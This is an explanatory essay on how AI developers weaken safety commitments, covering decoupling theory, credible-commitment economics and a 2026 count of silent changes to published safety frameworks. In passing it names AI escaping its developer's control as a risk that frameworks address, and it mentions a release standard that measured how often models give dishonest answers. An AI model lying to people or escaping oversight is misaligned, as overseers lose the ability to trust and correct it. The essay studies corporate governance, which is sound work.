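# How AI developers weaken or withdraw safety commitments that have begun to bind

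## What does it mean to loosen a commitment that had begun to bind?

Companies that develop advanced AI have made public promises about what they will not build, sell or release. In 2018 Google ruled out AI for weapons. In 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set up a research team to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. That year Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to pause training stronger models if its safety measures fell behind. No law required these promises. Google and Anthropic have since withdrawn theirs, and OpenAI dissolved its team within a year.

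Some corporate promises never affect what a company does, and when the company drops one of those, outsiders lose little more than a false impression. They lose more when a company loosens a promise that has started to change what it does, or is just about to. Telling these two situations apart takes a few concepts from AI policy and the sociology of organisations.

### The parts of a safety framework

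Since 2023 many of these promises have sat in a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on how it will test for and respond to severe risks from its most capable models. The risks are mostly help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI that escapes its developer's control. Real frameworks are long, so an invented one is easier to work with. Suppose a company named Larkfield publishes this rule:

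> If a Larkfield model can guide someone without scientific training through making a dangerous virus, we will not release it until an outside laboratory has tested our safeguards and found them sufficient.

The first half of the rule sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers required safeguards once a model reaches it. Larkfield has to test each new model to find out whether it has reached the threshold. The second half is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release until the required safeguards are in place. Larkfield's version covers only release. A promise to stop training would restrict the company more, because it can still use an unreleased model in its own work.

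Larkfield might also include a competitor clause, which would let it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similar model without similar safeguards. If the clause is in the first edition, it is a condition of the promise that anyone relying on the promise can see. Larkfield takes back part of its promise if it adds the clause two years later.

Rules of this kind constrain a developer very little at first. When Larkfield publishes its rule, none of its models is near the threshold, so the company gets credit for caution well before it has to delay a product.

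### Decoupling and recoupling

Sociologists have for half a century studied decoupling, the gap between the formal policy an organisation displays and what it does. Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave the standard account in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They asked why organisations keep adding offices, programmes and procedures when much research had found that these do little to steer the daily work. They argued that organisations adopt such structures because the law, the professions and public opinion expect them, and that having them brings legitimacy and resources. But general rules often fit particular jobs badly, and following them to the letter would get in the way. So the organisation keeps the policy on display and lets the work vary with practical needs.

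Organisations maintain the gap between policy and practice by not examining it closely. Managers delegate the work to professionals. They make goals vague or replace them with ones that are easier to satisfy (in Meyer and Rowan's words, "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients"). Nobody pays much attention to figures that would show whether the policy works, and inspection becomes ceremonial. None of this requires anyone to lie, and Meyer and Rowan thought that people in such organisations acted in good faith and worked behind the scenes to make things come out right. They took no position on whether decoupling does harm overall.

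Meyer and Rowan wrote that an organisation whose policy conflicts with its work could also refuse the policy, follow it rigidly, admit that it doesn't fit, or promise reform. They thought each of these was only a partial solution, and that admission was a particularly bad one because it "sabotages the legitimacy of the organization". By that reasoning, a company should prefer quietly neglecting a policy to announcing a rewrite, because neglect lets it keep the credit for the policy. AI developers have done both. One plausible reason they sometimes announce rewrites is that neglect of a precise public rule is easier to catch than neglect was in the schools and hospitals Meyer and Rowan had in mind.

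There is direct evidence of decoupling in technology companies, though it concerns AI ethics in general rather than safety frameworks. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former staff whose job was to bring concerns such as fairness and privacy into products. Their colleagues were friendly about this work, but their leaders gave them little authority, and work that might have stalled a launch was at risk of going undone. The difficulty of quantifying the benefits also made the work harder, as did constant reorganisations, which broke up the working relationships they depended on.

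In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in similar ethics jobs in the United States. These staff were creating release procedures, standard documents and reusable technical tools, and they often succeeded in spreading them through their companies. But this work had limited effect on the direction of products, partly because the ethics staff had no authority over product decisions. Product teams responded to arguments about regulation or product quality, and much less to ethical concerns that involved neither.

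Both studies rely mainly on ethics staff's own accounts, and Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, so neither study can establish how common the problem is. But a safety framework could plausibly start out as they describe, as a policy with staff and paperwork but no power to delay a launch.

Ali and colleagues also distinguish a policy that people don't carry out from one that they carry out without achieving its purpose. If Larkfield's outside laboratory runs a test that no safeguard could fail, Larkfield has kept its commitment without protecting anyone. A commitment can therefore be ineffective even if nobody has loosened it.

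The gap between policy and practice can also close through recoupling, in which a policy that was mostly for show comes to govern real decisions. Tistad, Wallin and Carlström (2022), in *A comparison of three organisational levels in one health care region*, describe it as decoupling in reverse and add that little is known about how to bring it about. They compared how politicians, senior officials and unit managers in a Swedish health region understood a policy of "person-centred care". Some of the officials and managers said that no action was needed because care was already person-centred. They may have been right, but the policy was too vague for anyone to tell, which is a reason to care whether an AI company's threshold is precise.

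Two studies from 2010 show recoupling as it happens. In *The Myth Incarnate*, the sociologist Tim Hallett observed an urban elementary school where "accountability" had been an official ideal that left teachers free to run their own classrooms, until a new principal began to enforce it. The teachers became disoriented and turned against the principal. In *From Ritual to Reality*, András Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-communist country where officials had adopted a reform only for show because they disliked it on ideological grounds. As newer staff with different convictions gained influence, the agency began to follow the policy in earnest.

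In both places, particular people did the recoupling over the objections of others, so it seems the recoupling can be reversed when those people leave or lose an argument.

Re-decoupling means loosening a policy that has begun to govern real decisions or is about to. The term is an analyst's label, because organisation theory has standard terms for a gap between policy and practice and for the closing of that gap, but none for its reopening.

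The label "re-decoupling" is also slightly awkward. Suppose Larkfield deletes its virus rule and then does exactly what the new text allows. Its conduct now matches its policy, so there is no decoupling by Meyer and Rowan's definition. But its conduct no longer matches the earlier commitment, which employees, customers and governments may have relied on. The term therefore makes sense only if conduct is compared with the old text. If it were compared with the current text, a company could eliminate any breach by editing the document.

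### Two senses of "binding"

A commitment is binding in practice if it changes a decision the organisation would otherwise have made. It is legally binding if a court, regulator or contract partner can enforce it. People often confuse the two, but a commitment can be one without being the other.

Suppose the outside laboratory finds a hole in Larkfield's safeguards, and Larkfield holds its model back for six weeks to fix it. The rule was binding in practice, although nobody could have sued over it. Now suppose Larkfield writes the same laboratory test into a contract with a government customer, then skips the test, and the customer never asks about it. That commitment is legally binding but has not changed what Larkfield does. Meyer and Rowan observed similar behaviour among government agencies, accrediting bodies and boards of trustees, which often take an organisation's credentials at face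 value because checking would disturb a relationship that suits everyone.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a commitment was binding in practice, because that depends on what the company would have done without it. A delayed release is good evidence, as is money spent on a safeguard with no commercial use, but neither is conclusive. Larkfield might have delayed its release by six weeks anyway to fix an unrelated bug, and then credited the safety policy.

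The same question separates a commitment that never bound from one that bound and was then loosened. Suppose Larkfield deletes its virus rule after three years in which no model came near the threshold. The rule had never changed a decision, so deleting it undoes nothing that was working, though it still matters because it removes a restraint on future models. It would be re-decoupling if Larkfield had held back one model under the rule, disliked having to do so, and deleted the rule before the next model was ready.

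A case between these two is harder to classify. Early tests suggest that Larkfield's next model will cross the threshold, and the company rewrites the rule a month before the final results. It makes sense to count this as re-decoupling even though the rule has not yet stopped anything, since otherwise a company could avoid the label by acting quickly. The drawback is that the judgement then depends on what the company knew and when, and outsiders seldom have good information about that.

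### Ways of loosening a commitment

Deleting the promise is only the most obvious method. Each of the following would weaken Larkfield's virus rule:

- Deleting the text: the next edition of the framework has no rule about viruses.
- Narrowing the scope: the rule now covers models that Larkfield offers to the public, and no longer those it supplies to business customers.
- Raising or blurring a threshold: "can guide someone without scientific training" becomes "can carry out the whole project unaided" (raised) or "poses a significant biological risk" (blurred).
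- Adding an exception: Larkfield inserts a competitor clause.
- Removing the staff or budget: Larkfield moves the people who run the virus tests to product work and does not replace them.
- Leaving the text but not applying it: a model crosses the threshold in March, and Larkfield releases it in April without the laboratory test.

Blurring a threshold deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Outsiders can at least dispute a raised threshold, but they have no fixed standard to appeal to when Larkfield decides case by case whether a model has crossed a blurred one. Meyer and Rowan listed vague goals among the ways organizations keep formal policy separate from actual work.

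These methods also leave different traces. Any change to the wording will show up in a redline, a document that marks every difference between two versions. Someone then has to judge whether the change is material, meaning that it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly they are bound, what the company discloses or what consequences follow. A silent revision is a material change that the developer's own account of the revision leaves out. The term applies whatever the motive, since whoever wrote the summary may have thought the change too small to mention.

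Comparing versions of a published framework won't show that a company disbanded a team or skipped a test. Evidence of those comes from employees, journalists, or the company's own announcements, and it tends to be late and incomplete. So a count of changes in published frameworks can miss a good deal of loosening, and a framework whose wording hasn't changed for years may no longer be in force.

### Timeline of the main AI cases

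- June 2018: Google publishes AI principles that rule out designing or deploying AI for weapons.
- July 2023: OpenAI announces its Superalignment team and promises it 20% of the computing power secured to that date.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with a pause commitment.
- December 2023: OpenAI publishes the first version of its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.
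- May 2024: OpenAI dissolves the Superalignment team.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies promise, at a summit in Seoul, to publish safety frameworks.
- October 2024: OpenAI disbands its AGI Readiness team, which advised on preparing for AI that matches human abilities.
- February 2025: Google removes the weapons pledge from its AI principles.
- April 2025: OpenAI revises the Preparedness Framework and adds a competitor clause.
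- May 2025: Anthropic narrows the range of attackers that one of its security standards covers, and days later applies the standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4.
- February 2026: OpenAI disbands its Mission Alignment team.
- February 2026: Anthropic issues a new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy without the promise to pause on its own.

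## Why do commitments give way once they cost something, and when is that a fair correction?

By the time a safety promise delays a product, the developer has already had much of the benefit of making it. Staff have joined because of the promise, and legislators have seen less need for a law. Economists and political scientists worked out the logic of this problem long before AI companies faced it, mostly by studying governments.

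### Promises that stop being worth keeping

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can make the best available choice at every moment and still do worse than if it had committed to a rule in advance. In one of their examples, the government doesn't want anyone to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for dams. People would live elsewhere if they believed this, but they can see that once the houses are built, the government will prefer building dams to letting them flood. So they build there anyway, and the government ends up paying for the dams.

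The "no dams" plan is time-inconsistent, meaning it is the best plan at the start but no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society gains by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would invent less.

An official who decides after people have acted ignores how their expectations of the decision affected what they did. This is reasonable in a way, because nobody can change what people have already done. Kydland and Prescott assumed officials who shared the public's aims and thought about the whole future, so the failure can occur without greed or short-sightedness. A developer's managers could therefore publish a pause commitment sincerely and, three years later, with the same values, find that dropping it looks best.

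People who understand this should discount the promise from the start, as the house-builders did, so an unenforced pledge should bring a developer very little credit. If such pledges do bring credit, the audience either is too trusting or expects something to make developers keep them.

### What makes a promise credible

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants the seller to believe that he won't pay more than $16,000. Saying so is useless if the seller knows what the house is worth to him. The buyer could instead make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, which is more than it is worth to him. The seller can see this,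 so the buyer gains by giving up some of his freedom.

Schelling pointed out that the legal "right" to be sued sounds like a burden but lets corporations borrow money and sign contracts. A company without it would struggle to find anyone willing to rely on its promises. It could still stake its reputation, but only if outsiders can see both what it promised and what it did. Schelling also warned that loopholes and loosely defined limits weaken a commitment, because everyone can foresee that the parties will use them.

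A promiser can also hand over a "hostage", something valuable that it loses if it breaks the promise. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to trade between companies. He thought such commitments appear there mainly alongside specialised investments that are hard to reverse. Larkfield, the invented developer with the virus rule, could place $300 million with a trustee who must give it away if the company releases a model that the outside laboratory has not tested.

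A hostage secures a promise only if the person who gives it values it enough. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman tells how King Stephen of England took John Marshal's son as security for an agreement during a siege. John broke the agreement anyway and replied to the king's threats that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. The hostage failed as security both because John could bear the loss and because Stephen couldn't bring himself to kill the boy.

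North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that the same rule has very different effects depending on whether a ruler can easily revise it. They use the history of a loan to James I, who borrowed about £100,000 in London in 1617 for one year at 10 per cent. When the year was up, he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded a renewal, and he paid no interest over the next several years. Charles I later cut the rate to 8 per cent on his own authority, and the lenders waited until 1628 for their money.

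Reputation restrained rulers who expected to need more loans, but it tended to fail in major wars, when a ruler who might not survive cared less about future credit. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of its loans and could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years. North and Weingast take this as evidence that lenders trusted the new arrangement. They are probably right, though Parliament had also agreed to provide enough tax revenue, which would have reassured lenders by itself.

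### A worked model

These ideas fit into one inequality. Let C be what it costs Larkfield to keep its pledge. Let d be the probability that outsiders notice if it abandons the pledge, P the reputational loss if they do, and L any legal penalty it can expect to pay. If Larkfield cares only about money, it keeps the pledge when

C < (d × P) + L

The numbers below are invented and are in millions of dollars. Each delay is the time Larkfield would need to bring its safeguards up to the promised standard.

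| Case | C | d | P | L | Expected penalty | Pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week delay | 20 | 0.5 | 200 | 0 | 100 | Kept |
| Two-month delay | 150 | 0.5 | 200 | 0 | 100 | Dropped |
| Two-month delay, everyone notices | 150 | 1 | 200 | 0 | 200 | Kept |
| Six-month delay | 400 | 0.5 | 200 | 0 | 100 | Dropped |
| Six-month delay, everyone notices | 400 | 1 | 200 | 0 | 200 | Dropped |
| Six-month delay, with a legal penalty | 400 | 0.5 | 200 | 350 | 450 | Kept |

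Larkfield keeps the pledge through a two-week delay, but outsiders can infer almost nothing from that about what it would do if the delay were six months. Better monitoring would be enough to make it keep the pledge through a two-month delay but not a six-month one, because even certain exposure costs Larkfield no more than P. A legal penalty isn't capped at P, but it has to be large. With d at 0.5, any penalty below $300 million is too small to protect the pledge through a six-month delay, and a fine of $1 million would make no practical difference.

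In the model, d and P are fixed, but Larkfield can influence both. If it quietly skips the laboratory test, d is low. If it deletes the rule in public, d is close to 1, but a good explanation may reduce P. Schelling noted that someone who retreats from a commitment needs an excuse, preferably a reinterpretation of the original commitment that the other side will accept. Timing also matters, because Larkfield bears C now and much of P later. A company that expects rivals to overtake it, much like a king at war, will give later losses less weight.

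The model also leaves out conviction. Some managers will keep a promise at a loss because they think it is right, and some employees will make trouble for managers who don't. Either would make a pledge more likely to last than the table suggests, but only while those people stay and have influence.

### What rivals change

Competition raises C, because a delay loses more business when customers can go elsewhere. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a review of AI governance arrangements, observes that voluntary commitments are under steady pressure to erode because rivals can spend less on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further and argues that a company can't credibly promise to maintain its safety standards without outside enforcement. Whether that is right depends on what each company gains when its rival holds back.

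In this example, Larkfield has a single rival, Brackwell, and each decides whether to keep its safeguards. Each cell lists Larkfield's payoff first and Brackwell's second, and higher numbers are better. The first table shows a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Brackwell keeps | Brackwell drops |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield keeps | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Larkfield drops | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Larkfield does better by dropping its safeguards whether Brackwell keeps its own (4 rather than 3) or drops them (1 rather than 0). Brackwell faces the same choice, so both drop their safeguards and get 1, although each would get 3 if both kept them.

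The second table is an assurance game. It might apply if an accident at either company would ruin the market for both, because each company would then gain less from a head start won by cutting safeguards than from a safe industry.

| | Brackwell keeps | Brackwell drops |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield keeps | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Larkfield drops | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here Larkfield wants to keep its safeguards if Brackwell keeps its own (a payoff of 4 rather than 3), and to drop them only if Brackwell drops its own (1 rather than 0). Both companies can settle on keeping their safeguards and get 4 each, but if neither trusts the other, they can both end up dropping them and get 1 each.

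Suppose Larkfield announces that it will keep its safeguards as long as Brackwell does. In the assurance game, Brackwell can believe this because Larkfield would lose by breaking its word, and the announcement removes the fear of being the only one to hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, the announcement achieves nothing because Brackwell knows that Larkfield would gain by dropping its safeguards once Brackwell had kept its own. A legal penalty of 2 for dropping safeguards would help by reducing the payoffs for doing so from 4 to 2 and from 1 to −1. Both companies would then do better by keeping their safeguards, whatever the other did.

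Repetition can also help people keep commitments. Schelling imagined two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each is tempted to cheat, but if they split the gifts into many small ones, neither risks more than one instalment. The same reasoning applies to some extent to AI developers, because they release models often, but it applies less if they believe that one release could decide who wins.

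The race argument is that a developer who pauses alone gives up its lead to less careful rivals and prevents nothing. Anthropic used a version of it in 2026 when it withdrew its promise to pause on its own. The argument is serious if developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do. But then the developer should also want enforceable rules that bind everybody, and it is fair to check whether it has supported them. If their situation is closer to an assurance game, in which each would rather pause as long as the others do, the withdrawal itself does damage because it gives rivals a reason to expect that the developer won't pause.

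Some safety commitments include a clause that lets the developer relax them in response to what competitors do. If the developer itself judges whether the clause applies, it can point to whichever competitor is least careful. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve developers' frameworks and found that several measure risk relative to competitors. They warned that this could let standards weaken collectively over time. Each company could truthfully say that it was no worse than the rest, even as standards fell across the industry.

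### The incentive not to find a crossed threshold

A developer can avoid the burden of a pledge without changing the text if it never declares that a model has crossed the threshold. In most cases the developer wrote the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results. Suppose Larkfield's virus test gives a borderline score. Larkfield would have to delay the release by six months if it declared the threshold crossed, but it could release on schedule if it ran another round of tests or decided that "guide someone" means guidance through every step. Outsiders who never see the score would have little chance of noticing.

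Commitments can give way without anyone falsifying anything. People tend to demand stronger evidence for a conclusion that would work against their interests, and vague wording makes that easy. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition, and that most developers use phrases like "may consider" even for steps as large as pausing development.

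Developers don't always give in to the incentive to avoid declaring a threshold crossed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out a crossed threshold. These announcements would be stronger evidence if the developers had lacked the required safeguards, since a company that already has them loses little by declaring a threshold crossed.

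### When loosening a rule is learning

Developers write safety frameworks for abilities that no model yet has, so some of their rules will be wrong. Larkfield may discover that its virus test measures knowledge anyone could get from a textbook, or that the only qualified laboratory has a nine-month queue. Keeping the rule would then delay a product without making anyone safer, and occupy staff who could work on risks the rule missed. Critics who treat every revision as a betrayal also give companies a reason to promise nothing definite.

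Some organisation scholars defend promises that a company can't yet keep. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argued that a gap between words and deeds can improve a company's social and environmental conduct, known as corporate social responsibility (CSR). They use "aspirational talk" to mean descriptions of an organisation that its current practice doesn't live up to. In *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), they explain how such talk can lead to action. An authorised spokesperson states the aim in public, and employees, journalists and activists then demand that the company act on it. The company may eventually end up committed to more than it intended.

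Aspirational talk only works if people keep up the pressure. Christensen and colleagues warn of "aspirational inflation", in which audiences hear so many lofty aims that they stop expecting any of them to matter. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) describes how members of an organisation can disengage when its leaders keep repeating claims that practice contradicts. Scholars disagree about which outcome to expect. The case for aspirational talk draws on studies of particular companies, such as Shell, which can't show how often it succeeds.

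Even if the defenders are right, their argument supports making ambitious promises much more than withdrawing them. Aspirational talk does good when companies improve their practice to match it, but a developer that loosens a binding rule is changing its promise to fit what it wants to do. In *Timely Hypocrisy?* (2020), the same three scholars discuss deferment, where a company postpones a goal but still acknowledges it. They think deferment can lead to better conduct later if the company publicly justifies the delay and outsiders hold it to a new timetable. Larkfield might, for example, announce that its laboratory test will start a year late and explain why. Once it has deleted the test, outsiders have no timetable to hold it to.

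Public regulators have a more orderly way to learn, known as planned adaptive regulation, in which a rule includes a schedule for its own revision and specifies who will review the evidence. The US Clean Air Act, for example, requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its national air quality standards every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. The review can tighten a standard as well as relax it, and its date doesn't depend on when a company wants to launch a product. This is compatible with Kydland and Prescott's case for rules, which is an argument against deciding afresh each time, because a rule can set out in advance how policy will respond to new facts.

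### Six tests for telling correction from retreat

Outsiders can rarely see a developer's motives, and Stelling and colleagues note that without change logs and reasons for the changes, outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening. They can still ask six questions about any revision, though each question can mislead.

1. Had the commitment changed a decision, or was it about to? If it had, the revision undoes something that was working. But a rule can work invisibly, by steering a company away from projects that it never announces.

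2. Does the new text permit what the old text forbade? A redline usually settles this. A "yes" shows that the rule is looser, but the old prohibition may have been pointless. A "no" is only partly reassuring, because the company may have changed a definition elsewhere or cut the staff who applied the rule.

3. How close was the change to the moment when the commitment would bind? A rewrite a month before the final test results suggests that cost was the reason. However, developers learn most about a threshold as a model approaches it, so honest corrections will cluster there too. A company that sees the cost coming can also retreat a year early and look unhurried.

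4. Did the developer list and explain each change? *Silent Revision* (2026) measures how often developers fail to. An omission may be an oversight, though, and a candid, complete account of a retreat is still an account of a retreat.

5. Did the developer add anything of equal force? If Larkfield replaces its laboratory test with a government inspection that can block a release, the public has probably lost nothing. Page counts are a poor guide here, since ten pages of new reporting duties don't equal one ban on release. The replacement is also a fresh promise, which may give way in its turn when it becomes expensive.

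6. Who had to approve the change? A rule that managers can rewrite alone is weaker than the same rule with an outside veto. But Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, a reply to North and Weingast, argues that extra vetoes make a government's promises more credible only under some alignments of political interests. A board whose members all gain from an early launch may approve whatever the managers propose.

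The answers will sometimes conflict. Suppose Larkfield drops its laboratory test two weeks before a launch, but publishes a full redline and gives good evidence that the test was faulty. The timing suggests retreat, while the openness suggests correction. The most informative evidence here is what replaces the test, because a company that objects only to a faulty test has good reason to replace it with a better one.

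## How much have published safety frameworks been weakened?

The six tests apply to one revision at a time. Finding out whether developers in general have been retreating requires counting revisions. *Silent Revision*, a September 2026 study by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, was the first to do this systematically.

It covers the twelve developers that have published safety frameworks, and includes any explanations they have published for their revisions. Five of them (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia) have issued only one labelled version. The results therefore come from the other seven: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Google DeepMind, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them.

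### How the count works

Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, however weakly. For each commitment, Zhu recorded whether the developer kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, moved it to another document, or added it for the first time. Zhu counted only material changes, ignoring rewording that left a commitment's scope and force unchanged.

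Further rules cover borderline cases. "Will" is treated as a stronger commitment than "aim to", followed by "may" and then a recommendation. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is material, because the developer has committed to everything on such a list, but dropping an item after "for example" is not. A change that tightens a commitment in one respect and loosens it in another counts as a weakening.

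Zhu then asked whether someone who had read only the developer's own account of the revision would know that this commitment had moved in this direction. If so, the change is announced. If the account points to the right group of commitments but leaves out what happened to them, the change is partly announced. Anything less is silent. There are two versions of the silent revision rate, depending on how one treats the partly announced changes:

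strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI published a twelve-item changelog with its April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework. Zhu found 42 material changes in that revision. OpenAI fully announced 18 of them in the changelog, including the new competitor clause, partly announced 14, and left out 10. So 57% of the changes were not fully announced (the strict rate), and 24% were not announced at all (the lenient rate).

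### Which way the commitments moved

Developers loosened far more of their existing commitments than they tightened. Of 306 material changes to commitments already in a framework, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The share stays between 67% and 78% when any single company is left out.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
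|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2025 to 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, February to September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 to April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 2025 to 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
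| Naver, 2024 to 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, 10 to 20 February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no account | no account |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | no account | no account |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | no account | no account |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | no account | no account |

The 75% figure excludes the 173 commitments that developers added. If every addition counts as a strengthening, just under half of all material changes were loosenings. Counting additions this way is probably too generous to the developers, since an addition can matter less than a removal, but ignoring them would also be wrong. Zhu gives every change equal weight, so the totals don't show whether a framework became weaker overall.

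They also cannot show how many of the loosened commitments had ever changed a decision, and so how many of the 230 changes were re-decoupling.

### How much the developers explained

Across the eight revisions that came with an account of what changed, 64% of 392 material changes were silent under the strict reading and 30% under the lenient one. These rates depend on how finely one divides the text. For example, a company that loosens three commitments and describes them in one vague line adds three silent or partly announced changes to the count. When Zhu counted sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

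The rates also leave out xAI, which explained none of its revisions. Counting all 88 of its changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71%. But the rates also leave out five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, where the rate is zero by definition because a redline shows every edit. Zhu traced one of those revisions in full and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's accompanying prose fully identified only three.

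Longer accounts of revisions were not much more complete. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 revision ran to about 14,000 words, yet under the strict reading it left 58 of 86 material changes unidentified. Stelling and colleagues had cited that revision as a sign that more transparent change is feasible. Anthropic did explain at length why it no longer promised to pause on its own, but readers can know a company's reasons without knowing which commitments it changed. Accounts with more separate items tended to leave less out, though eight revisions are too few to be sure.

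### Oversight or decoupling?

Under the strict reading, 130 of 187 weakenings (70%) were silent, compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). Zhu considers two explanations for the difference.

One explanation comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. She used "structural secrecy" to describe how specialisation prevents any part of an organisation from seeing the whole. Changelogs can have this problem because the people who write them know which changes they meant to make and can easily miss the rest. This would explain many omissions, and why many changelogs name a theme but not the commitments under it. But it gives no reason for changelogs to omit weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones, since people who overlook changes by accident should miss both about equally often.

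Decoupling does give a reason. If a company maintains a policy partly to satisfy outsiders, it will tend to describe what it adds and say less about what it loosens. Zhu therefore reads the difference as decoupling, while drawing no conclusion about intent. (The gap here is between a policy and the company's description of it, rather than between policy and conduct, so this stretches Meyer and Rowan's idea a little.)

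The argument is plausible but not very strong. Zhu acknowledges that changelog writers may simply be enthusiastic about the new parts, which would produce the same pattern without any concern for appearances. Companies should be most eager to display new commitments, yet 62% of these were silent. The difference almost vanishes under the lenient reading, where 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. Developers seem to hint at both kinds of change about equally often, but to be less clear about the direction when they are weakening a commitment.

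The difference appears within seven of the eight revisions, which makes it less likely that one company accounts for it. Some of those comparisons involve very few commitments. OpenAI, for example, strengthened only two existing ones.

### Who did the coding

Anthropic's Claude assisted with the first pass through the 710 commitments, and Zhu then reviewed the doubtful cases. Other runs of Claude repeated the coding as a check. No one besides Zhu coded the commitments independently, and Zhu had also written the coding rules and held the hypothesis. Using Claude is somewhat awkward because Anthropic is one of the companies under study, although its revisions had some of the highest shares of weakening.

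The models agreed well on whether a change was material and which way it went, but less well on whether the developer had announced it. Two models coded a sample of fifty commitments and scored about 0.6 against the study's own codes on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most of the disagreement was over "announced" versus "partly announced", and the comparison of weakenings and strengthenings depends on that distinction.

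The lenient rate is also fragile. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that most changes loosen a commitment is more robust. In the sample, that share was 77% and 78% based on the two models' codes, compared with 85% based on the study's own codes.

The study also has no comparison group. Banks or airlines might describe revisions to their policies just as badly, in which case 64% would be ordinary.

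### What four developers changed

Google DeepMind sets a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Before September 2025, a model crossed it if people could use it, or had used it, to substantially accelerate AI progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. The company then revised the threshold, announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. The new version refers only to "historical rates", with no number or dates, and applies only once a model "has been used" in this way.

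The doubling was only an example, as "e.g." indicates, but it gave outsiders something specific to argue from. They now have to argue about what "substantially" means. The removal of "can" may matter more, because a threshold that applies only once a model has already accelerated research gives less warning.

Stelling and colleagues compared the same two versions and found further loosening. Google DeepMind had written that its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model poses acceptable risk, "will be updated" through further testing. It changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". It also replaced the names of the three internal councils that oversee these decisions with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". When deciding whether to release a model, the company may now also consider how much risk the model adds compared with competitors' models. Zhu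 counted 17 weakenings in this revision, none of them fully announced.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision had more strengthenings (ten) than weakenings (six), along with eleven additions. It also had the lowest strict rate of any revision with an account. Even so, the company fully announced eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the weakenings.

In its February 2025 framework, xAI committed to letting external red teams, specialists who try to defeat a system's protections, test its safeguards. By August, it had replaced this with a statement that it "may" give vetted red teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues also noticed that xAI had changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases to "we may notify". xAI said nothing about the changes, though it had labelled the February text a draft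 and could reasonably have said that it was still working out what to promise.

xAI strengthened three existing commitments and weakened one in December 2025, but in June 2026 it again mostly weakened them. Until then, a model could be released only if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. This standard was lenient, but anyone with access to the model could check it. xAI replaced it with a general requirement that risks be "acceptable".

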